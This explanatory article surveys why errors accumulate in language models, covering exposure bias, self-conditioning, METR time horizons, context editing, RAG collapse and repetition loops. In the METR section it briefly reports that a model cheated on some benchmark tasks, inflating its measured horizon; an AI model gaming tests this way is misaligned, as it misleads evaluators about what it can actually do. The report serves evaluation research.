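Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step t of a T-step task then results in T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives an upper limit of εT(T + 1)/2 on the average number of wrong steps. With ε at 0.1%, the learner gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages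 would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A language model is in a similar position because it trains on given text but then continues from its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analysed text generation as imitation learning and found that exposure bias made errors accumulate, which lowered the quality of the text. They also explain why perplexity fails to capture this accumulation. Perplexity, like the KL sum, measures predictions on given text, so a model can have good perplexity and still handle its own mistakes badly.

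The standard remedy in imitation learning is to let the learner act, then have the expert show what to do in the situations it reaches. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed in 2011 that mistakes then grow only in proportion to length, provided the expert can recover easily from the learner's mistakes. The expert's guidance has to depend on what the learner did, unlike the fixed targets in the running-product task. In reinforcement learning, if a response makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right final answer, the reward makes the correction more likely too.

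The quadratic limit also assumes that unfamiliar situations lead to failure. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant objected that text unlike the training data can still be coherent and true. Web text also contains typos, false starts and people correcting each other, so a language model is trained on far more examples of recovery from mistakes than a program that learns by copying a flawless driver.

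### Where the risk lies

Not every token is equally risky. After "the treaty was signed in", the year is easy to get wrong, while the full stop after it is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world. They cite a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with performance on downstream tasks, while perplexity on the other 91% was almost unrelated to it.

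Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens does not by itself stop the chance of an entirely correct text from falling exponentially with length. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and errors in the other tokens are ignored, the chance that the text is entirely correct is about 40%. Spreading the same total risk evenly, at 0.09% per token, gives almost the same result.

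The success rate for a long text depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the text's length. If 9% of tokens are always key tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and a success rate of about 0.01%. If k grows with the square root of the length, the rate is about 6%. If the text needs no further key decisions after the first 90, the rate stays at 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the text and may level off, but acknowledge that they haven't fitted these curves to data. If the share stayed at 9%, k would grow in proportion to the text, so their case depends on evidence that the share falls in longer texts.

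Dependence between errors can also raise the chance of a flawless output. With 100 steps and one error on average, independent errors leave 37% of outputs free of mistakes. If the average stays the same but errors come in groups of ten, because one wrong decision causes nine more errors, about 90% of outputs have none. A model that adopts a wrong year and calculates consistently from it makes errors of this kind.

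Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the success of majority voting, in which a model writes several chains of reasoning and the most common answer is used. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. That result is compatible with LeCun's formula, because if each chain is right 40% of the time and the wrong chains end in many different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one. Voting doesn't help when a model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

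### Getting back on track

Miranda proposes a simple alternative in which a model that has gone wrong can recover. At each step, a model on track leaves it with probability e, and a model off track returns with probability r. After n steps, the probability of being on track is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and r at 10%, the probability levels off at 91% as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests testing which formula better predicts the success of models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results.

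If even a small share of errors is permanent, the chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. An agent can correct a wrong sum, but it can't take back an email it has sent. LeCun's formula still applies if e counts only permanent errors. With an error rate of 1% per step, if one error in a hundred is permanent, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 6,900 steps instead of 69.

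A model must notice an error to recover from it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Tsui that compared how models handled the same errors in their own output and in text attributed to someone else. The models often corrected an error from another source but left the same error uncorrected in their own text. This blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89.3%, so the models could usually make the correction but did not start one.

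Petrova and Vejsiu also propose a mathematical explanation, but their proof contradicts itself. They derive that the effect of a word such as "Wait" must be below a certain threshold, then conclude that the effect must be above that threshold.

A likelier explanation is that writers usually correct their mistakes before publishing, so a model trained on finished text sees few corrections in the middle of a passage. Petrova and Vejsiu cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which reinforcement learning gave models a usable ability to correct themselves, while training on examples did not. But they also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which revising sometimes made the output worse.

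### Replacing what is already written

An ordinary model can add a correction, but the wrong tokens stay in its context. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, trained a model to go back and replace recent tokens. Suppose it writes "a", which fits a likely next word such as "day", but then draws "hour". The method draws the first word again given "hour", and will probably get "an". It then draws the second word again given "an", and can repeat the cycle.

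To teach this, the researchers moved some tokens in the training text a few places later, so that the model had to predict a token after seeing what follows it. Extra position information indicates which token to predict. The method relies on words being easier to predict when the next word is known. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, these predictions were considerably more accurate than ordinary next-token predictions.

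For two tokens, Gat and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary sampling is at most the error in the first token's probabilities plus the largest error in the second token's probabilities after any first token. The maximum error is smaller for resampling if predictions that use the following token are accurate enough and the repeated draws quickly lose the influence of the initial pair. After further training on 100 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion weights scored 5% to 10% higher, in relative terms, on common reasoning and coding tests. The method only revises a short stretch of recent text, so a wrong year several paragraphs back would remain.

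A checker can remove longer mistakes. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with an accuracy of 99.9%, and the model must get all of them right. Without checks, it succeeds 37% of the time. Suppose instead that a perfect checker examines the work after every 100 steps and makes the model redo any block that contains an error. Each block is right 90% of the time, so the model eventually completes the whole task after writing about 11% more text. If the checker misses 5% of faulty blocks, the success rate is still about 95%. It still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but much more slowly, because only the errors that the checker misses remain.

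*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves more generally that the amount of accumulated error depends on how strongly the tokens of the desired output depend on each other. The error has an upper limit if these links are mostly short and a lower limit if they extend across the whole text. In both cases, an ideal checker can reduce the error by occasionally inspecting and correcting the text.

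### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mainly by testing agents on software tasks with a clear measure of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. This length reflects the task's difficulty and does not measure how many tokens the agent writes or how long it works, which may be far less time than the expert needs.

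GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has very few tasks that long, so its estimates became less precise as models improved.

Horizon estimates also came to depend on what counts as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its horizon was about 11 hours if the runs in which it cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

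*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new test suite are estimates.

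If a working week is 40 hours and the figures are comparable, the horizon has grown about seventeenfold since GPT-5. Under LeCun's formula, the error rate per hour of human work would have to have fallen to about a seventeenth of what it was. The growth is therefore consistent with exponential decay, but it shows that any such decay has not kept models from completing long tasks. Unlike a model writing a single uninterrupted text, METR's agents can also use tools and see the results, which gives them extra chances to recover from errors.

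How success varies between tasks is a better test of the formula. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every hour of human work carried the same risk of failure, all six attempts would have the same result on only 3% to 7% of these tasks. A single error rate for all tasks is therefore wrong, but errors within each task could still be independent if the rate varies between tasks.

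Length also matters less for some tasks than the formula predicts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed with length for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a system that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length.

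Success on these benchmarks does not carry over fully to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

METR's own research also supports this. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when the assessment covers the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. An agent can run a test suite and fix whatever fails, but has no such test for a research plan. This may explain part of the gap, although everyday work also requires background knowledge that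 METR's self-contained tasks do not.

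## How a model's earlier answers change its later ones

A language model often becomes more likely to make a mistake when its input contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect researchers call self-conditioning. This follows from its training, in which it learns to predict how a text continues from what came before. The exponential-error argument leaves out this effect because it assumes that each mistake is independent of earlier ones.

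Suppose that 90% of the worked calculations in the training data come from careful writers, who get 1% of lines wrong, and 10% from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. A good predictor gives the first line about a 3% chance of being wrong. If that line is wrong, the writer is probably careless, so the chance of an error in the next line rises to 14%. If the first ten lines are all correct, the chance of an error in the next line is about 1%.

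These predictions are sensible when somebody else wrote the text. But when the model writes the calculation, its own wrong line also counts as evidence of carelessness, and the model continues as a careless writer would. Even if its probabilities were perfect, it would write a careless calculation 10% of the time, while its users want a careful one every time.

Earlier answers can affect later ones even when the questions differ. The experiments in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, then asked a different yes-or-no question. The earlier answer shifted the later one, although the conversation contained no instruction to answer consistently.

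### Pólya's urn

A thought experiment by the mathematician George Pólya shows what this kind of feedback does over many steps. An urn contains one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it together with a new ball of the same colour, and draws again. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After n draws, r of them red, the chance is

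P(next ball is red) = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

The early draws matter most. The first one changes the chance of red by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 100 balls, another draw changes it by less than one point. The proportion of red balls therefore settles at a different level in each run. After ten draws, every number of reds from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so 18% of runs have produced only one colour, compared with 0.2% for ten tosses of a fair coin.

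The average over many runs does not move. If R of the N balls are red, the expected proportion of red after the next draw is

(R/N) · (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) · R/(N + 1) = R/N

The urn also gives the same probabilities as a predictor that reads a series of right and wrong lines and starts out considering every error rate equally likely. An urn that starts with one red ball and nine white ones models a more reliable writer, with each red draw standing for an error. On average across runs, the error rate is 10% at both the first step and the thousandth. But about 9% of runs eventually settle at an error rate below 1%, and 4% settle above 30%.

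This helps explain why the same model can do well in one conversation and badly in another on the same task. It does not explain why average accuracy would fall as a conversation gets longer. That would happen only if errors had a stronger effect than correct answers, or if something else added errors as the text grew. In the urn, for example, if each red draw added two red balls and each white draw added only one white ball, almost all the balls would eventually be red.

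### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured self-conditioning with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives five-letter words values between −99 and 99. At every turn the user supplies one word, and the model adds its value to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (42) and "chair" (−17), the correct answers are 42 and 25. The models had to answer without written reasoning. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

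The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the chance of making no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on.

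Length alone could have caused this decline, because models often do worse with long contexts. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers wrote the model's side of the conversation with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Because they chose where the errors went, the result can't be due to some parts of the task being harder than others.

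Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not histories with errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may include a series of wrong answers.

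Keeping only the most recent turns in the context considerably improved Gemma3-12B's performance. The gain may come both from removing older answers and from shortening the context. Older turns could be dropped only because each total depends solely on the previous total and the new word. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but accuracy dropped sharply once the checks had used up the context.

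Real agents show similar behaviour, though the evidence is weaker. The researchers reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers did not plant the errors in these runs, so earlier errors may not have caused later ones.

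### Whether reasoning protects a model

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary chain of thought did not prevent the effect in the other models.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards the right result, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh on each turn. Its reasoning did not refer back to its previous answers.

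*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it. The artificial mistakes differed from those the models made themselves, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes.

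Wrong solutions can also mislead reasoning models on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from three open models chosen for each task, and the researchers kept only problems that these models solved some of the time. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy by 33 percentage points, GPT-5's by about 3 and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2.

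Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. A test with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, suggests why. The researchers drew each arithmetic expression as a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Models' new attempts were closer in structure to a wrong attempt when they had read it first. In the running-sum task, a model can ignore the old totals and add up the values again, but in a competition problem it has to find an approach, and a failed attempt seems to draw it towards the same one.

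When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell with each revision. Taking the most common of several independent answers raised its accuracy. The model generates these answers separately, so an early mistake in one does not affect the others.

Being good at a problem only partly protects a model from the effect of earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports almost no correlation between Gemma2-9B's accuracy on science questions without earlier errors and its accuracy after ten turns with wrong answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different test and after two such turns, the correlation was 0.73.

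However, many errors do not make the final answer wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced an error into one step of a model's correct reasoning and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong final answer in 28% of cases. The model corrected the error in 27%, and in the remaining 45% it reached the right answer without correcting it.

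### Conversations without the model's own turns

Chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn. Researchers can therefore edit the model's earlier answers, keep the user's messages the same, and see how the next answer changes.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, compared answers given with the full history and with several shorter versions of it, using 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the answers, and GPT-5 judged which were better. For three of the four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers of about the same quality or better. Keeping only the last exchange also worked for three of the four. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the entire history lowered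 it a lot.

Much of the history was unnecessary, since GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that a model could answer without it. Some follow-ups also contained enough detail for a model to answer them. For example, if a user asks for Python instead of Java, the model can write the new program from the original request.

Most of these tests used replies from the original conversations, which other models had written. A further test used each model's own replies instead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did at least as well without seeing their replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers when they saw them.

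Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. An AI classifier found this in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

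To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the errors they retested recurred. This was an easy test to pass, because unrelated text contains no plot detail or UMAP setting to carry over. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again even with its original replies in place.

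Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, scoring answers with the usual tests for each task. They used a benchmark by Laban and colleagues that splits a task into pieces and reveals one per turn. On a 100-point scale, five models scored 14 to 22 points lower this way than when they received the whole task at once. The researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

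Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a gain of about a seventh of the average loss from splitting up the task. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required function calls (instructions to run outside software) and fell by 13 on programming tasks, where an earlier reply may contain useful code. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points across all tasks, while the other four models gained.

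On tasks where each answer is either right or wrong, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Successes outnumbered failures by more than two to one before the edit, so the net gain was only 108 answers out of 1,924.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from shortening the text. On 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply, and the gain barely changed, at 6.8 points compared with 6.9. In 40 conversations, they had Qwen3-14B regenerate its final answer with the history unchanged. Answers after the edited history scored 36 points higher than the regenerated ones, so chance differences between runs can't account for the gain. But they had chosen conversations that had gone badly, so the effect would be smaller in general.

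They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. On average, 32% of these replacements improved the final score, 11% lowered it and 58% made no difference. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect. The results were somewhat unstable. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

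Whether a model's earlier replies help it depends largely on whether the user's messages contain all the necessary information. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares tasks where they do with tasks where they do not. In Laban and colleagues' benchmark, the user eventually supplies all the information, but the model's early replies contain guesses about what is still missing. Leaving the model's replies out of the history raised accuracy on 107 database tasks from 56% to 69%.

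The opposite happened on tau2-bench, where an agent handles simulated customer-service calls and runs diagnostic tools. The tool results appear only on the agent's side of the conversation. Without them, agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps, and every model scored 0%. Three models that had the full history scored 68% to 79%. Ordinary chat includes some of both kinds of task. For example, a request to improve the second sentence of a draft makes no sense without the draft.

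Summarising a conversation does not necessarily remove a mistaken assumption. On the same 107 database tasks, a model scored 53% when given faithful summaries of the conversation, slightly below the 56% it scored with the full text. The summariser did not point out any errors in 340 summaries. Accuracy rose to 76% when a separate model wrote a new description of the task from the user's messages alone, and the conversation continued from that description and whatever earlier work seemed correct.

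That separate model must describe the task without seeing the earlier replies. In small tests on difficult problems, adding its analysis to the conversation raised accuracy from 60% to 80% in mathematics and from 16% to 53% in programming. When the separate model could also read the replies, accuracy was 40% in mathematics and 11% in programming, lower than with no analysis. A model that reviews a conversation can therefore make the same mistaken assumption as the model that wrote the replies.

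### When a mistake remains outside the text

Deleting a wrong statement from a chat removes it completely, but if an agent's mistake has changed a file or a database, editing the history does not undo that change.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using agents that filled in a plan, such as a meal for each day of the week. They saved 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same state with different versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next two or three entries that needed work were correct at the end.

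| History the model received | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original history, including the wrong action | 50% |
| Original history and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original history and a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The useful note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but the note improved the results and the rewrite worsened them. The rewrite made the entry look finished while the plan still held the wrong value, so a model might leave the entry alone. That can't fully explain the loss, because more of it came from the other entries, for reasons Pakhomov and colleagues could not determine. The note may have helped not only because it was true but also because it came as a user message, since models find errors more readily in other people's text than in their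 own.

In their second experiment, on a set of everyday computer tasks called AppWorld, the researchers let an agent write to a database, then either kept the change or undid it. They also chose whether the agent's history contained a message that the write had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models then completed.

| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
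|---|---|---|
| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |

In both rows, models did better with the true message. When the message wrongly reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the action. In tasks where that action added a record to the database, the model added the record again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message also said that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the model to repeat the action.

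A false record can also arise without any editing. In the runs that supplied the cases for the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the plan contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved. Removing the original error from the history would make such cases harder to repair. The most useful edit in these experiments added a correct account of the error, but this required the right value, which may not be available to the software that manages an agent's history.

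### Text that returns through a search engine

Text written by a model can return to that model in a new conversation if someone publishes it online. Many chat systems search the web and add the pages they find to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This is still a context loop, because the model's weights stay fixed.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this for 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In each cycle, a model answered the question ten times using a set of web pages. The model then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, with instructions not to change their content. These articles were added to the original pages or replaced them. The simulations used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

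Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same people, products or places. If a question didn't call for a list of names, it counted as collapsed when every pair of answers they compared said essentially the same thing. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. Depending on the experiment, 2% to 32% of questions already met the definition at the start. Collapse did not occur in control runs without the model's own articles.

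A single new article was often enough to cause collapse. In one version of the simulation, each cycle replaced one original page with a new article. After the first replacement, 23% of the questions that asked for a list had collapsed, compared with 29% when new articles replaced all the pages at once.

The models cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of pages by people. Their own articles answered the questions more directly, which explains part of the difference. But among pages that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited 38% of their own and 13% of the others. The models may be more likely to cite text in their own style, or they may cite these articles more because an article based on a model's answer naturally supports the same answer.

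Nine simulations of the Twitch question ended with nine different sets of names. In one simulation, xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often, disappeared. As in Pólya's urn, early chance differences had a lasting effect.

Most of these simulations lost nearly all variety, whereas Pólya's urn keeps its original balls and usually settles on a mixture of colours. When a new article replaces an old page, any name found only on that page is lost. Names also tended to appear in a larger share of the answers than of the pages, so a small lead grew faster than it would in the urn. In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed available alongside the new articles, and a search tool selected from both. Between 74% and 83% of those simulations still ended in collapse, and the search tool selected the model's own articles disproportionately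 often.

Questions whose first answers named many different things were somewhat more resistant to losing variety. The simulations left out the new pages people would keep publishing and assumed that search engines would find and show the model's articles. They therefore show that this loop can remove variety, but not that it is already doing so.

Druck and Smith, whose company Graphite has its own prompt-tracking tool, used an AI-text detector to estimate that 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were at least partly AI-written. They could not tell how many of these pages repeated ChatGPT's own answers. A detector would also miss an article by someone who asked ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then wrote about them in their own words.

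## Repetition, cycles and stable end points

When a model repeatedly processes its own output, the text can stop changing or begin to repeat. This happens within single answers, in texts that a model rewrites many times, and in conversations between two copies of one model. The terms for describing it come from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

### A chain with five texts

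Suppose a model keeps rephrasing a sentence, and only five versions of it are possible.

| Current version | Next version |
|---|---|
| A | B (70%) or E (30%) |
| B | C (80%) or A (20%) |
| C | D (100%) |
| D | C (100%) |
| E | E (100%) |

Version E is a fixed point because the model returns it unchanged. C and D form a two-step cycle. A and B are transient, meaning the chain may pass through them but eventually leaves them for good.

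Under greedy decoding, a chain that starts at A runs A, B, C, D, C, D and so on. An attractor is an end point that the process reaches from many starting points. The cycle of C and D is an attractor because A and B also lead to it. E is not an attractor, because no other version leads to it under greedy decoding. With sampling, a chain from A ends in the cycle 65% of the time and at E 35% of the time.

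When each output is fed back as the next input, greedy decoding on a finite set of texts always ends in a fixed point or a cycle. With N possible texts, the chain of outputs must repeat one within N steps. The same input always gives the same output, so the chain then repeats everything that followed that text the first time. A limit on length makes the set finite.

This argument does not explain why cycles appear quickly. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. If each sequence had a fixed successor picked at random, a chain would typically run for about 10⁴⁷ steps before its first repeat. Greedy chains from real models often repeat within a few steps, so the cause must be that the models' outputs are heavily concentrated on certain texts.

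Softmax gives every token some probability. When a model samples its outputs, any text can therefore follow any other, and the chain will eventually leave any cycle it enters, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. A chain may also keep producing new texts for as long as anyone could run it.

A sampled chain can still stay in one cycle for a long time. If C and D each lead back to A 1% of the time, the chain stays in the cycle for 100 steps on average, and about 60% of stays last longer than 50 steps. Whether a chain seems to have settled therefore depends partly on how long researchers watch it.

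### Loops within a single answer

While a model writes an answer, its state is the whole context, which grows with every token. Repeating a sentence does not return the model to an earlier state, because the context now contains another copy. The repetition continues because each copy makes the next more likely.

As with self-conditioning, this follows from learning to predict text. Some texts repeat themselves, such as song lyrics and recurring decimals. Suppose that one text in 1,000 repeats its last sentence 95% of the time, and all others do so 1% of the time. A good predictor gives the first repeat a chance of about 1%. The chance of another repeat rises to 9% after one repeat, 86% after two and 95% after three.

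In this example, a repeat is unlikely at first, so greedy decoding would never begin the loop and something else has to start it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what causes loops in open reasoning models working on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times.

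All the models looped at low temperature. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. Models trained on a larger model's answers looped far more often than the larger model did. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, the two rates would be the same, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause of looping.

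They describe two ways in which it could produce loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student has learned when to restate the fact, but cannot tell which of five possible steps is the right one. Training then leads it to divide the 70% equally, giving each step 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable single option, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. In general, if the teacher restates the fact with probability p and the student confuses n steps, each step gets

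(1 − p)/n

The student restates the fact under greedy decoding whenever this is less than p. With p at 30%, confusing three steps is enough.

A model can also get stuck in a loop by making the same mistake repeatedly. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. It made an error in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error. Small errors in a model's probabilities tend to recur at similar points in the text, and greedy decoding makes the same choice every time, even if that choice is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

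Another example shows that a loop depends on the model as well as the text. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating how to form a two-letter word. The researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text, up to just before the final loop, and it made substantial progress under greedy decoding.

Many developers recommend raising the temperature because it stops most loops, but this doesn't teach the model the missing step. At high temperature, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher model.

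*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, but on 7% of the contest problems in AIME 2025. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the 700 problems.

Repeated digits were common in every kind of model, but repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. The distilled Qwen model repeated statements on 45% of the problems, compared with under 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lacks the same training in long reasoning. Reasoning models learn to go back and reconsider, which makes it easy for them to return to the same point.

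Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found less looping in larger models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of size varies by model family in Duan and colleagues' own figures. Looping falls from 62% at 7 billion weights to 50% at 32 billion in the distilled Qwen models, but stays at around 30% from 8 to 32 billion in the Qwen3 models. Larger size seems to reduce looping in some families and on some tasks, but it does not eliminate it.

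To study how loops begin, they also sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups by their internal vectors. The reasoning began to cycle through the same groups before it repeated any wording, and words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common just before the loop. Once the loop started, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero, and its internal vectors became nearly identical from one repeat to the next. The model attended mainly to the beginning of the text and to the latest tokens, which by then were all part of the loop. Because the ideas repeat before the wording does, software can detect many loops early and interrupt them.

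### Rewriting a text many times

A model that rephrases its own text in separate calls can't copy older versions from its context, yet it often returns to them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. At each step they kept the most probable of ten candidates. The results tended to alternate between two groups of similar versions. To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one from two steps earlier:

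τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the version after i steps, and d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An exact two-step cycle has a τ of 1. τ was 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B, so the texts usually came close to repeating but didn't repeat exactly.

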